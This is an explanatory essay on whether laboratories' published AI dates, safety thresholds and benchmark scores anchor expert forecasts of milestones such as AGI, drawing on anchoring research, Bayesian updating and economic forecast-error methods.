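# Do published AI targets and timelines anchor expert forecasts?

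## What does it mean for a published target to anchor a forecast?

Anchoring occurs when an estimate moves toward a number more than the information in that number justifies. Psychologists have studied it in general-knowledge questions, valuations of goods and social judgments. It could plausibly also affect forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because forecasters are exposed to published numbers. Companies announce when they expect to build a system, regulators and companies write capability levels into their rules, and research groups publish test scores.

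Suppose a forecaster expects an AI milestone, such as a system that can do the whole job of a software engineer, in 2040. A laboratory then announces a target of 2028, and she moves her forecast to 2036, a third of the way to the laboratory's date. The announcement may have anchored her. She may also have learned something from it, or she may think the announcement itself will bring the milestone forward.

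### Three readings of the same move

If the forecaster's move is anchoring, she has moved further toward 2028 than her view of the laboratory's knowledge justifies. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe the bias as the systematic influence of "random and uninformative starting points" on decisions. A common explanation is that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it, and stop too early. Here, the forecaster would start at 2028, think of reasons why the laboratory will be late, and stop at 2036 when she runs out of reasons. Chapman and Johnson put more weight on another explanation, that an anchor makes some considerations come to mind more easily than others. A person who has just read "2028" would then think more readily of the case for an early date.

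The same four-year move could be sensible learning. A laboratory has seen experiments that outsiders have not, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems. It also warns that these leaders want to promote their work and raise money. How far the forecaster should move depends on how much she trusts each estimate. If she thinks her own is twice as precise as the laboratory's, and that the two err independently, she should move exactly one third of the way to the laboratory's date. If she thinks the date is mostly fund-raising, she should hardly move. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. But a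 biased source can still be informative when the direction of its bias is known. For example, if a laboratory's dates tend to be four years too early, a 2028 date is decent evidence for 2032.

Forecasters can also learn second-hand, from changes in each other's forecasts. The forum post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) tracks how several forecasters have changed their dates, and its author treats that history as evidence for changing his or her own. This is reasonable, but if the other forecasters all moved because of one laboratory's announcement, someone who adjusts for both their forecasts and the announcement counts the same evidence twice.

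The last possibility is that the announcement is self-fulfilling. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) notes that a prediction can make its outcome more likely by swaying decision-makers, markets and public sentiment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, say that optimistic AI forecasts can have this effect by drawing funding and talent. Their historical example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation of a regularity in the growth of computer chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association then made it the baseline of its technology roadmaps, and firms and governments planned around it. Moore himself came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with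 the predicted pace. A forecaster would have been right to move toward the roadmap's dates even if its writers knew nothing that she did not. But an announcement may not always make its date more likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that an optimistic narrative can also provoke regulation that changes the path of AI development in ways nobody intended.

Learning and self-fulfilment are easy to confuse because both make it reasonable for a forecaster to move her forecast toward a laboratory's published date. They differ in what would happen if the laboratory kept that date secret. If the forecaster is only learning about progress already under way, secrecy would affect her knowledge of the milestone's date but not the date itself. Secrecy would delay the milestone if announcing the date brings it forward by attracting money and engineers.

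We can't tell from the move from 2040 to 2036 which explanation is right, and more than one may apply. Two of the four years might come from learning, one from an allowance for new investment, and one from anchoring. Asking the forecaster for her reasons is of limited help, because an anchored forecaster will usually have reasons too.

A number that she knows is random would be a better test. Suppose she draws a year from a hat and gets 2028. The draw contains no inside knowledge, and nobody will build a data centre because of it, so if it still pulls her forecast toward 2028, the remaining explanation is anchoring. An experimenter would need to compare groups of people who drew early and late years, since any one person's forecast may change for other reasons. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports a similar argument by Chapman and Johnson that evidence for anchoring is strongest when the number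 is uninformative, because people then have no rational reason to follow it. *Fooling with facts* is itself an experiment with app users, and it could not fully meet that condition because its hints had to contain relevant information or the users would have lost interest.

It matters whether forecasters know that a number is random. If a survey prints an arbitrary year without explanation, a sensible respondent may assume that the researchers chose it for a reason and try to learn from it. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) therefore varied how much participants learned about the process behind the number before they valued a good. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which studies language models rather than people, raises an extreme version of the problem. When a question concerns an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt,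 so adopting it is arguably rational. To separate bias from sensible use of a signal, researchers would want questions on which respondents have different amounts of knowledge. AI forecasters fall somewhere in the middle of that range, since they know a good deal about current systems and much less about those of 2036.

An experiment with a randomly drawn number can show that a forecaster is open to anchoring, but it does not show how much of her response to a real announcement is bias. Laboratories do not choose their dates at random, so a date may carry information that she is right to use. Economists also have to separate anchoring from learning when they run information experiments, in which they give people a fact and measure how their beliefs change. Their interest is in the learning, and Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, in a working paper on the design of such experiments, treat numerical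 anchoring as a nuisance to reduce.

### Who makes the forecasts, and in what form

Several groups forecast AI milestones, and they differ in what they know. Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed thousands of researchers who had recently published AI papers. These researchers understand the technology, but 80,000 Hours observes that this does not make them good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts monthly questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) traces the group to a four-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, in which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked out the top 2% of their volunteers.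 The tournament's questions concerned geopolitics and economics, so skill at them may not carry over to AI. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts. Its AGI question had received nearly 2,000 forecasts by early 2026, seemingly from people with an unusual interest in AI.

Other forecasters build explicit models that derive a date from stated assumptions about such things as computing power and research speed. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" model of 2020. (The anchors in the title are biological reference points such as the brain's computing capacity, not the bias.) A laboratory's announced date is not an input to such a model, but it could influence the forecaster's choice of assumptions without anyone noticing. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in those assumptions can shift the result by decades.

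The groups overlap. LEAP includes superforecasters, and Eli Lifland, a leader of the superforecasting group Samotsvety, also worked on the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario. Company leaders also make forecasts, but they matter to anchoring mainly because others see their dates.

Most of these forecasters give probabilities, and a single year summarizes them. A forecaster's median year is the year by which she thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, so their median year was 2033. Surveys often report the median answer across a group as well, so "the median expert's median year" is the middle one of the experts' median years. If 2040 in the opening example is a median year, the forecaster already saw a fair chance of the milestone coming much earlier, and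 the laboratory's 2028 date would not introduce a possibility she had ruled out.

A conditional forecast holds only if some stated condition comes true. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of this sort, asking eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow under several hypothetical conditions. People who quote such a forecast can easily leave out the condition. LEAP's AGI question, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asks how likely AGI is before 2100 and, if it does come by then, in what year. The median expert answered 80% to the first part and 2050 to the second. Someone who held both views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and her unconditional median year would be later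 than 2050. A laboratory's announcement could also lead her to raise the 80% and keep 2050, and anyone who looked only at the year would wrongly conclude that the announcement had no effect on her forecast.

Resolution criteria are the rules that settle whether a forecast came true. For LEAP, AGI exists when more than half of the panelists agree that a system meets its written definition. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which requires robotic skills. 80,000 Hours thinks this requirement makes the Metaculus definition too strict, but also thinks the definition is too loose, since a system could meet it without being able to do most remote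 jobs.

A question's wording can change even the kind of quantity forecasters estimate. In one LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios, respondents estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that such answers may not be probabilities of the scenarios.

How far a forecaster should move toward a published target depends partly on whether both dates refer to the same event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it affects society. If the laboratory's 2028 refers to an in-house system and the forecaster's 2040 refers to a product on sale that meets LEAP's definition, the two dates may conflict far less than the twelve-year gap suggests. She could accept the laboratory's claim in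 full and still have good reason to stay near 2040. If she moves a long way because she missed the difference, her mistake is misreading the target rather than anchoring on it.

### The published numbers

A signal is any published target, timeline, threshold or score that a forecaster may use. The most obvious signals are the dates laboratories publish, which can be targets or timelines. A target is a capability that an organisation says it aims to reach by a given date. A timeline is a prediction of when a milestone will be reached, whether or not the person making it is working toward it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* recounts a timeline from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The AI company Anthropic also gave a timeline when it predicted powerful AI systems for late 2026 or early 2027.

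The difference between a target and a timeline affects what a forecaster can infer. A person who gives an honest timeline believes the date, or can attach a probability to it. A manager may set a target that she expects to miss, because a demanding date makes people work faster. But a target usually comes with staff and money, so it is more likely to be self-fulfilling. The "2028" in the opening example could be either, and the forecaster should find out which before changing her forecast. Timelines can also turn into targets, as Moore's Law did once the chip industry began to plan by it.

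A scenario describes one course of events in detail, with dates, so that readers can think through what would follow. Those dates need not be anyone's median estimate. *AI 2027* traces a path of very fast progress, and the accompanying forecast for "superhuman coders" gave roughly a 25% chance that they would arrive in 2027. A reader who remembers only the year in the title may mistake a possibility for a central estimate.

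Thresholds usually have no date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that require stricter precautions when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, and lawmakers can also set thresholds. Some thresholds are based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Compute is easier to observe than a capability, but Sarma and colleagues call it crude because the same amount does not always produce the same capability. Even without a date, a threshold could affect a forecast. A forecaster may assume that nobody would write a rule for a capability unless they thought it was fairly near, or she may adopt the rule's level as the one to forecast.

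Benchmark scores are a different kind of signal because they measure what a model has already done. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and its operators often publish the trend in scores as well as the latest one. METR's benchmark measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When LEAP asked how long the horizon at 80% success would be by the end of 2026, the baseline was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A number like this, printed in a survey question, is a reference value. Anchoring on it is harder to detect than anchoring on a year drawn from a hat, because the current score is relevant and should pull a good forecast toward it to some extent.

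## How is anchoring measured?

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment much like the draw from a hat. Subjects estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in a group that got 10 from the wheel and 45% in a group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

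If the experimenter assigns the numbers at random, the two groups should know about the same amount on average, so only the number can explain a large gap between their answers. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer, or what any one subject would have said without the wheel, so the design also works for an AI milestone that nobody has reached. One group of forecasters would say whether the milestone will come before or after 2030, and a second group would do the same for 2060. Each forecaster would then estimate the date, and the experimenter would compare the two groups' estimates.

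People can also generate their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which served as their anchor.

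The form of a question can have a similar effect. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one group picked values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds for each. If the form of the question made no difference, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. The researchers attributed the difference to the second group starting from the printed value or from even odds. A survey about AI can ask for the year by which a milestone has a 10% chance, or for the chance that it happens by 2030. The two questions might produce different forecasts from the same people even if no laboratory had published a date.

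### The size of the effect

The anchoring index divides the gap between two groups' median estimates by the gap between their anchors, which makes it possible to compare a gap of 20 percentage points with a gap of nine years. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), which is 20/55 or 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did.

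The index depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. If one group of forecasters saw 2030 and another saw 2300, their answers might differ by 20 years. That is a large effect, but the index would be only 0.07. To deal with this, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first put their questions to a calibration group that saw no anchors. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so both were fairly extreme but still numbers some people would give unprompted. They could also convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's answers, which let them pool questions with different units.

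A calibration group also shows whether one anchor has a stronger effect than the other. Suppose forecasters without an anchor give a median of 2045, those who first consider 2030 give 2038, and those who first consider 2060 give 2047. The overall index is 9/30, or 0.3. But the early date moved its group by 7 of a possible 15 years and the late date by only 2 of 15, a difference that matters to researchers worried about laboratories' optimistic dates.

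These experiments can be small. *Anchoring effect*, a chapter on the subject, describes a classroom demonstration with four pairs of general-knowledge questions and only 20 participants. Small samples would make it easier to test AI experts, who are few and busy. However, 20 people are enough only because the effect on difficult general-knowledge questions is large, and it may be smaller for experts answering questions in their own field.

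A large index can reflect wide uncertainty as well as strong bias. Lee and Morewedge (2021) treat anchoring as a failure to correct far enough within the range of answers a person finds plausible. Suppose a forecaster thinks any date from 2030 to 2070 is plausible. After an early anchor, she might start at 2030 and move only halfway to the middle of her range, stopping at 2040. After a late anchor, she would start at 2070 and stop at 2060, so her two estimates would be 20 years apart. A better-informed colleague whose range is 2045 to 2055 would stop at 2047.5 or 2052.5, which are five years apart. The less certain forecaster looks four times as anchored, although both correct halfway. Lee and Morewedge therefore use a skew index, which divides the distance between the estimate and the end of the range nearest the anchor by the width of the range. It is 0.25 for both forecasters, and would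 be 0.5 for an estimate in the middle of the range. To calculate it, an experimenter has to ask for the earliest and latest plausible dates as well as a best guess.

### Why a random number has any effect

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and they disagree about whether an anchor changes what people believe.

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early. If it is right, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, and people with a reason to be accurate should move further away. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, which is some evidence against this explanation. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the prediction about time in four studies with 898 participants and could not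 confirm it. They recommend discarding the current version of the model but still think some model of adjustment is the most promising route for future research.

Chapman and Johnson prefer an explanation known as selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings some considerations to mind more easily. Here the first question, about whether a milestone will come before or after the anchor, would bring those considerations to mind. The effect should then be strongest when both questions concern the same milestone, and weaker if the forecaster has to list reasons for a very different date before she gives her own. She should also answer the second question faster after a plausible anchor than after an absurd one, because she can reject an absurd date without recalling anything useful. But Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of the theory's key results.

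Frederick and Mochon proposed a third explanation, scale distortion, in 2012. On this view, the anchor changes how a forecaster uses the scale but not what she believes about the milestone. If she has 2028 in mind, 2045 seems very late, so she may write 2038 for a milestone she thinks is moderately far off, where she would otherwise have written 2045. The effect should appear when she answers in calendar years, like the anchor, and disappear when she answers in another form, such as saying which of two milestones will come first. Anchoring vanished in the two studies by Röseler and colleagues that replaced the usual numerical answer with a visual scale or a choice between two options. Scale distortion could explain this, but the studies were designed to test the effect of time.

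How worried we should be about anchoring depends on which of these theories is right. If selective accessibility is right, an anchored forecaster really expects the milestone sooner and may act on that. If scale distortion is right, her plans should stay the same, and only the survey's readers are misled. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant numbers had a large effect on doctors' judgments but no effect on their choice of treatment. That fits scale distortion, but the doctors might also have chosen the same treatment at either probability. An experiment on AI forecasts could ask forecasters for a decision along with each date, such as how to divide a research budget between short-term and long-term projects.

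### Measuring the response to an informative number

Economists' information experiments are better suited to numbers that may be informative, such as a laboratory's target. The experimenter records a forecast (the prior), shows the forecaster a number (the signal), and asks for the forecast again (the posterior). The weight on the signal is the distance the forecast moves toward the signal, divided by the distance from the prior to the signal. If the prior is 2045, the signal is 2028 and the posterior is 2040, the forecast has moved 5 of 17 years, so the weight is 5/17, or 0.29.

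To say whether 0.29 is too much, we need to know what an ideal reasoner would have done. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about her own date has a standard deviation of 10 years, which means roughly that she sees a two-thirds chance of the milestone coming between 2035 and 2055. She thinks the laboratory's date has an error with a standard deviation of 15 years. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped and the errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the weight as her own variance (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the sum of the two variances:

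$$w = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 15^2} = \frac{100}{325} \approx 0.31$$

A perfect Bayesian with her beliefs would have moved 5.2 years, slightly more than she did. Her five-year move is no evidence of bias.

The answer depends heavily on how reliable she thinks the laboratory is. If she thinks its error has a standard deviation of 30 years, the right weight is 0.10 and she should have moved less than two years. At 5 years, the right weight is 0.80 and she moved too little. Any weight between 0 and 1 is correct for some level of trust in the laboratory. The experimenter therefore has to ask her how reliable she thinks the laboratory is, and should ask before she sees its date, because afterwards she may choose an answer that justifies her move.

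The right weight also depends on whether the forecaster's errors are independent of the laboratory's. Both have probably read many of the same papers and seen the same benchmark scores, so they may be wrong in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the right weight in the example falls from 0.31 to 0.14, and the right move falls from 5.2 years to 2.4, about half the five years she moved. Few forecasters could say how strongly their errors correlate with a laboratory's, so in practice the Bayesian benchmark is a range of weights.

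Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process) that there is no unique Bayesian answer when people don't know how a signal is generated. In their experiment, 377 US residents looked at photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then told them which side of 21 was more likely, and they could revise their answers. On average they moved 7 percentage points toward the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a confident first answer and hardly at all when it confirmed one. A standard model based on Bayes' rule fitted these changes worse than two alternatives. The participants were not experts and were not forecasting anything, but the result is a reason not to treat the weight as a fixed trait. A forecaster who gives a weight of 0.29 to a date 17 years from her own might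 give a quite different weight to a date five years from her own.

Some of the measured weight could still be anchoring in the narrow sense, since the forecaster has just read "2028" on the screen. Haaland and colleagues recommend several checks, including showing some respondents an irrelevant number to see whether it moves the same forecast. If 2028 moves forecasts by one year when presented as random and by five when attributed to a laboratory, the number alone accounts for perhaps one of those years. Another check is to collect some answers in words or on a different scale from the signal, which would also detect scale distortion.

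They also suggest a follow-up survey a few weeks later, because they consider numerical anchoring short-lived. If they are right, a change that lasts is more likely to be learning, but one that fades could be either anchoring or useful information that people forgot. AI forecasters may also read other news between the surveys, so the follow-up needs a comparison group that did not see the signal.

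A control group that sees nothing lacks the information given to the treated group, but it has also thought less about the topic. Haaland and colleagues describe using an active control group, which receives a different piece of true information. For AI, one group might see a laboratory's date of 2028 and the other a published expert median of 2050. This isolates the effect of the content, but the gap between the groups still mixes learning with anchoring, because forecasters could both learn from and anchor on either number.

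Some experimenters avoid the problem of unknown reliability by setting a message's reliability themselves. They tell respondents that the message is true with a stated probability, such as 80%, and otherwise says the opposite of the truth. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a model scored above some level on a test, and the message says that it did. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her answer to 73%, and an answer of 90% would be an overreaction. The experimenter has to know the truth to send such a message, so this works for test results that respondents haven't seen but not for the date of a future milestone. Haaland and colleagues add that the set-up is artificial and leaves more room for wishful thinking.

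### Forecasts outside experiments

Most AI forecasters have never taken part in an experiment, but many have left a record of their forecasts. Economists have tools for measuring anchoring in such records, and each tool needs different data.

An event study compares forecasts shortly before and after a dated event. If the median date on a forecasting site is 2033 on the day before a laboratory announces its target and 2032 three days later, the announcement may account for the difference. The researcher needs to know exactly when the news came out. A site that updates daily is better for this than a monthly survey, because other events can also change forecasts in the weeks between surveys.

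Other news is the main confounder. A laboratory may announce a target on the same day that it releases a model, and forecasters may be responding to the model. If forecasters expected the announcement, they may have changed their forecasts in advance, and the event study will then underestimate the effect. On an open forecasting site, the news may also attract new forecasters who predict earlier dates, which moves the median even if nobody has changed their mind. Following the same people over time avoids this last problem. For the other problems, it helps to track forecasts of a second milestone that is unrelated to the announcement. If forecasts for both milestones move equally, something other than the target was probably responsible.

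An event study uses only the forecasts, so it works for milestones that have not yet resolved. But even a perfect one measures the whole response to an announcement, including any sensible learning. The best it could do to separate anchoring from learning is to compare sources. If forecasters changed their forecasts as much after a celebrity's guess as after a date from a laboratory with unpublished results, it would be hard to call their response learning.

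Another method measures how much long-run forecasts respond to short-run news. Economists use it to judge whether people believe a central bank's inflation target. If they do, a surprising inflation figure this month should hardly affect their forecast for ten years from now. Economists call such expectations "anchored", which is usually praise and differs from the psychologists' meaning. The researcher regresses the change in the long-run forecast on the surprise, which is the published figure minus what forecasters had expected. A slope near zero indicates anchored expectations.

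For AI, the short-run news could be a benchmark score. Suppose a panel expects a score of 60% by the end of the year, the actual score is 75%, and the panel's median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2037. The date moved 0.2 years earlier for each percentage point of surprise. This calculation requires an earlier forecast of the short-run quantity and its actual value, but the long-run milestone need not have resolved.

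The slope is hard to interpret. A central bank can offset a month of high inflation, so a forecaster who trusts it has good reason to ignore that month's figure. Nobody steers AI progress back to a target, and an unexpectedly high score is often a good reason to expect later milestones sooner. The right slope is therefore not zero, and nobody knows what it is. A forecaster who stays at 2028 after a year of disappointing scores may be anchored on a laboratory's date, may have good reasons to think the scores don't matter, or may simply not have updated her forecast.

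The third tool checks forecasts against outcomes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress forecast errors on forecast revisions:

$$x - F_t = \alpha + \beta\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here x is the outcome, F<sub>t</sub> is the current forecast of it and F<sub>t−1</sub> is the previous forecast of the same outcome. The left side is the error and the bracket is the revision. The constant α measures any steady tendency to forecast too low or too high, and ε<sub>t</sub> is whatever the revision doesn't explain.

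If forecasters use all available information correctly, β is zero, because their latest revision doesn't predict the error in their new forecast. A positive β means they underreact: when they raise a forecast, the outcome tends to be higher still. A negative β means they overreact. Suppose a forecaster raises her prediction of a benchmark score from 50 to 60. If the score turns out to be 65, she didn't move far enough, and if it is 55, she moved too far. A single error could be due to chance, so the regression needs many forecasts and outcomes.

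The regression can also give different results for individual and average forecasts. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran it on 22 series of forecasts by professional economic forecasters. Individuals typically overreacted, while the average forecast usually underreacted. They explain this by arguing that each forecaster sees different news and overreacts to it, but doesn't react at all to the news others see, so the average moves too little. In their model, individuals respond to news about 50% more than they should. A researcher looking for bias should therefore use individual forecasts, because the average can underreact even when individuals overreact.

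Several things can produce a misleading β. The current forecast appears on both sides of the equation with opposite signs, so a typing error or a careless answer pushes β below zero and looks like overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues cite an argument that people in a winner-take-all accuracy contest will overweight their private information, since agreeing with everyone else is a poor way to win. This may matter for AI forecasts, some of which come from tournaments. If progress speeds up during the study period, forecasters who sensibly take time to recognise the change will raise their forecasts but still be too low, which gives a positive β.

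A negative β also wouldn't show which news the forecasters overreacted to. A researcher could test for a pull toward a laboratory's target by checking whether forecasts tend to fall between the target and the outcome. If forecasters move their forecast from 2045 to 2036 after seeing a target of 2028, and such milestones usually arrive around 2040, they gave the target too much weight.

The regression requires the outcome, so it can be used for year-end benchmark scores but not yet for unresolved milestones such as the arrival of AGI. Even for scores, there is little data. Bordalo and colleagues had surveys going back as far as 1968 and kept only forecasters with at least ten observations, and no panel of AI experts has run for anywhere near that long.

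A related test doesn't require knowing the outcome. If a forecaster uses her information well, she should not be able to predict her own next revision. Suppose she gives a 20% chance of a milestone by 2030, then 25% a month later, then 30%, then 35%. If her forecasts usually keep rising after a first rise, she should have raised them further the first time. The test works best with probabilities for a fixed deadline, because even a rational forecaster's median year can drift predictably as time passes. One series of rises is weak evidence, since she may have had three months of real surprises. A hundred forecasters with the same pattern don't add much if they were all reacting to the same surprises, so the researcher needs forecasts from many separate periods.

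## Do experts in other fields anchor on numbers they are shown?

Researchers have found that estate agents, judges and economic forecasters all shift their estimates toward numbers they have seen. How much of this is bias depends on the number, because some of the numbers were informative.

### Estate agents and listing prices

In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had students and estate agents tour a house and estimate its value. In both groups, participants shown a higher listing price gave higher estimates on average. In *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (2019), Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues gave agents and students a similar task and found an anchoring index of 67% for the agents and 86% for the students. An index of 67% means that raising the listing price by $100,000 would raise the agents' average estimate by $67,000.

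An appraiser could reasonably give a listing price some weight, though psychologists often treat this as bias because they think an appraiser should value the house and ignore the advertisement. The seller usually knows things about the house that a visitor can't see on a tour, and has often taken advice on local prices, but also wants a high price. A laboratory's target likewise comes from people with inside knowledge and a stake in the number.

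If every appraiser gives the listing price the same weight, the anchoring index equals that weight. By Bayes' rule, an agent should give the listing price a weight of 67% if she considers it twice as precise as her own judgment, and a student should give it 86% if he considers it about six times as precise. The students' weight may therefore be sensible. Da Silva and colleagues describe them as clueless without a listing price and suggest that they used it deliberately. The agents' weight is harder to defend because they should know more about house prices, but the index alone doesn't show that they were wrong.

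### Judges and dice

*Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for a prison sentence of either 34 or 12 months. Those given the higher demand imposed sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime. The anchoring index was just under 0.36, about the same as for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. The "prosecutor" was a computer science student, so the demand reflected little legal expertise, although a judge might still have thought the student had some reason for it.

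*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three studies of whether legal professionals anchor on a sentencing demand that carries no useful information. In the first, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants it was random, and in the third, participants rolled dice to set it. Sentences moved toward the demand in all three studies, and experienced participants were no less affected.

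A dice roll carries no information about the right sentence for a crime, so the right weight on it is zero and any pull toward it is bias. The dice study is therefore much better evidence that experts anchor than the listing-price studies are. But, like the draw from a hat, it doesn't show how much of the response to an informative number is bias.

Unlike a forecast, a sentence also can't be checked against an outcome. Judges often give very different sentences for identical cases, which suggests that experience does little to narrow the range of sentences they find acceptable. Experience probably does narrow the range of prices an estate agent finds plausible. This might be why the agents anchored less than the students, while experience made no difference among the lawyers.

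Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants in total. The average answers of the two groups being compared differed by 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, which are conventionally considered medium and large effects. They also found signs of publication bias. Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, so the true averages could be lower.

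### Economic forecasters and last month's figure

Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, studied forecasts that professionals made as part of their work. They used surveys from 1990 to 2006 on upcoming monthly economic releases to test whether the consensus forecast leaned toward previous months' figures.

Anchoring of this kind would leave a pattern in the errors. Let P be the previous figure, E the forecast people would make without anchoring, and a the weight they wrongly give to P. The published forecast is then

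$$F = (1-a)E + aP$$

and rearranging gives

$$E - F = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(F - P)$$

If E is right on average, the outcome will tend to be higher than the published forecast when that forecast is above the previous figure, and lower when it is below. For example, if the previous figure is 100, the forecast is 108 and a is 0.2, the outcome will be 110 on average. Researchers can test for this pattern without observing E. Campbell and Sharpe found it across a broad range of releases. Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, also found that past announcements predicted the errors in survey forecasts of economic statistics.

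The consensus could show this pattern even if no individual forecaster were biased. Each forecaster may have different private evidence about this month's figure and sensibly give some weight to last month's. The average forecast would then stay too close to last month's figure, for much the same reason that the average forecasts in Bordalo and colleagues' data underreacted. Campbell and Sharpe's result is therefore good evidence that consensus forecasts lean too far toward recent values, but weaker evidence that any one economist anchors.

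They also found that bond yields responded only to the part of the forecast error that anchoring did not predict. Traders had apparently noticed the bias and corrected for it, which they could do because new figures came out every month. Readers of AI expert surveys have no comparable record of errors in the experts' AGI forecasts, so they couldn't make the same correction with any confidence.

### Which effects replicate

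Anchoring on factual questions has held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many well-known findings in psychology. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated a set of classic experiments in 36 samples and reported a larger anchoring effect than the original study had. A forum post, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, points out that "larger" is misleading, because the gap between the groups' average answers was smaller than in the original. The standardised effect size was larger, possibly because the two studies calculated it differently, with the original figure being an average correlation across 15 questions. This doesn't cast doubt on the effect itself, but it is a reason to look at the gap in years or dollars as well as the standardised figure.

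Anchoring effects on what people will pay for things have replicated less well. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that arbitrary prices strongly affected how much people would pay for goods such as wine and small electronic items. Participants had a financial reason to answer honestly. After they stated the most they would pay, a price was drawn at random, and they bought the item at that price if it was no higher than their maximum. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (willingness to pay and willingness to accept), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries with two possible prizes. Incentives don't explain the difference, since the original experiment had them too. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people are fairly familiar with risky choices about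 money, so their decisions about lotteries may be relatively stable. Few people have comparable experience predicting when AI milestones will be reached.

A third group of experiments tested incidental anchors, numbers that people happen to see but never compare with the quantity they are estimating. A researcher's blog post, *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, concludes that these effects are not credible, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. If they are right, an AI forecaster is unlikely to be swayed by an unrelated number elsewhere on the page. A laboratory's date for an AI milestone is different because it is relevant to her forecast. But when she reads that date in the news, she is not asked whether the milestone will come before or after it. Experiments that ask this question may therefore overstate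 how much the date affects her.

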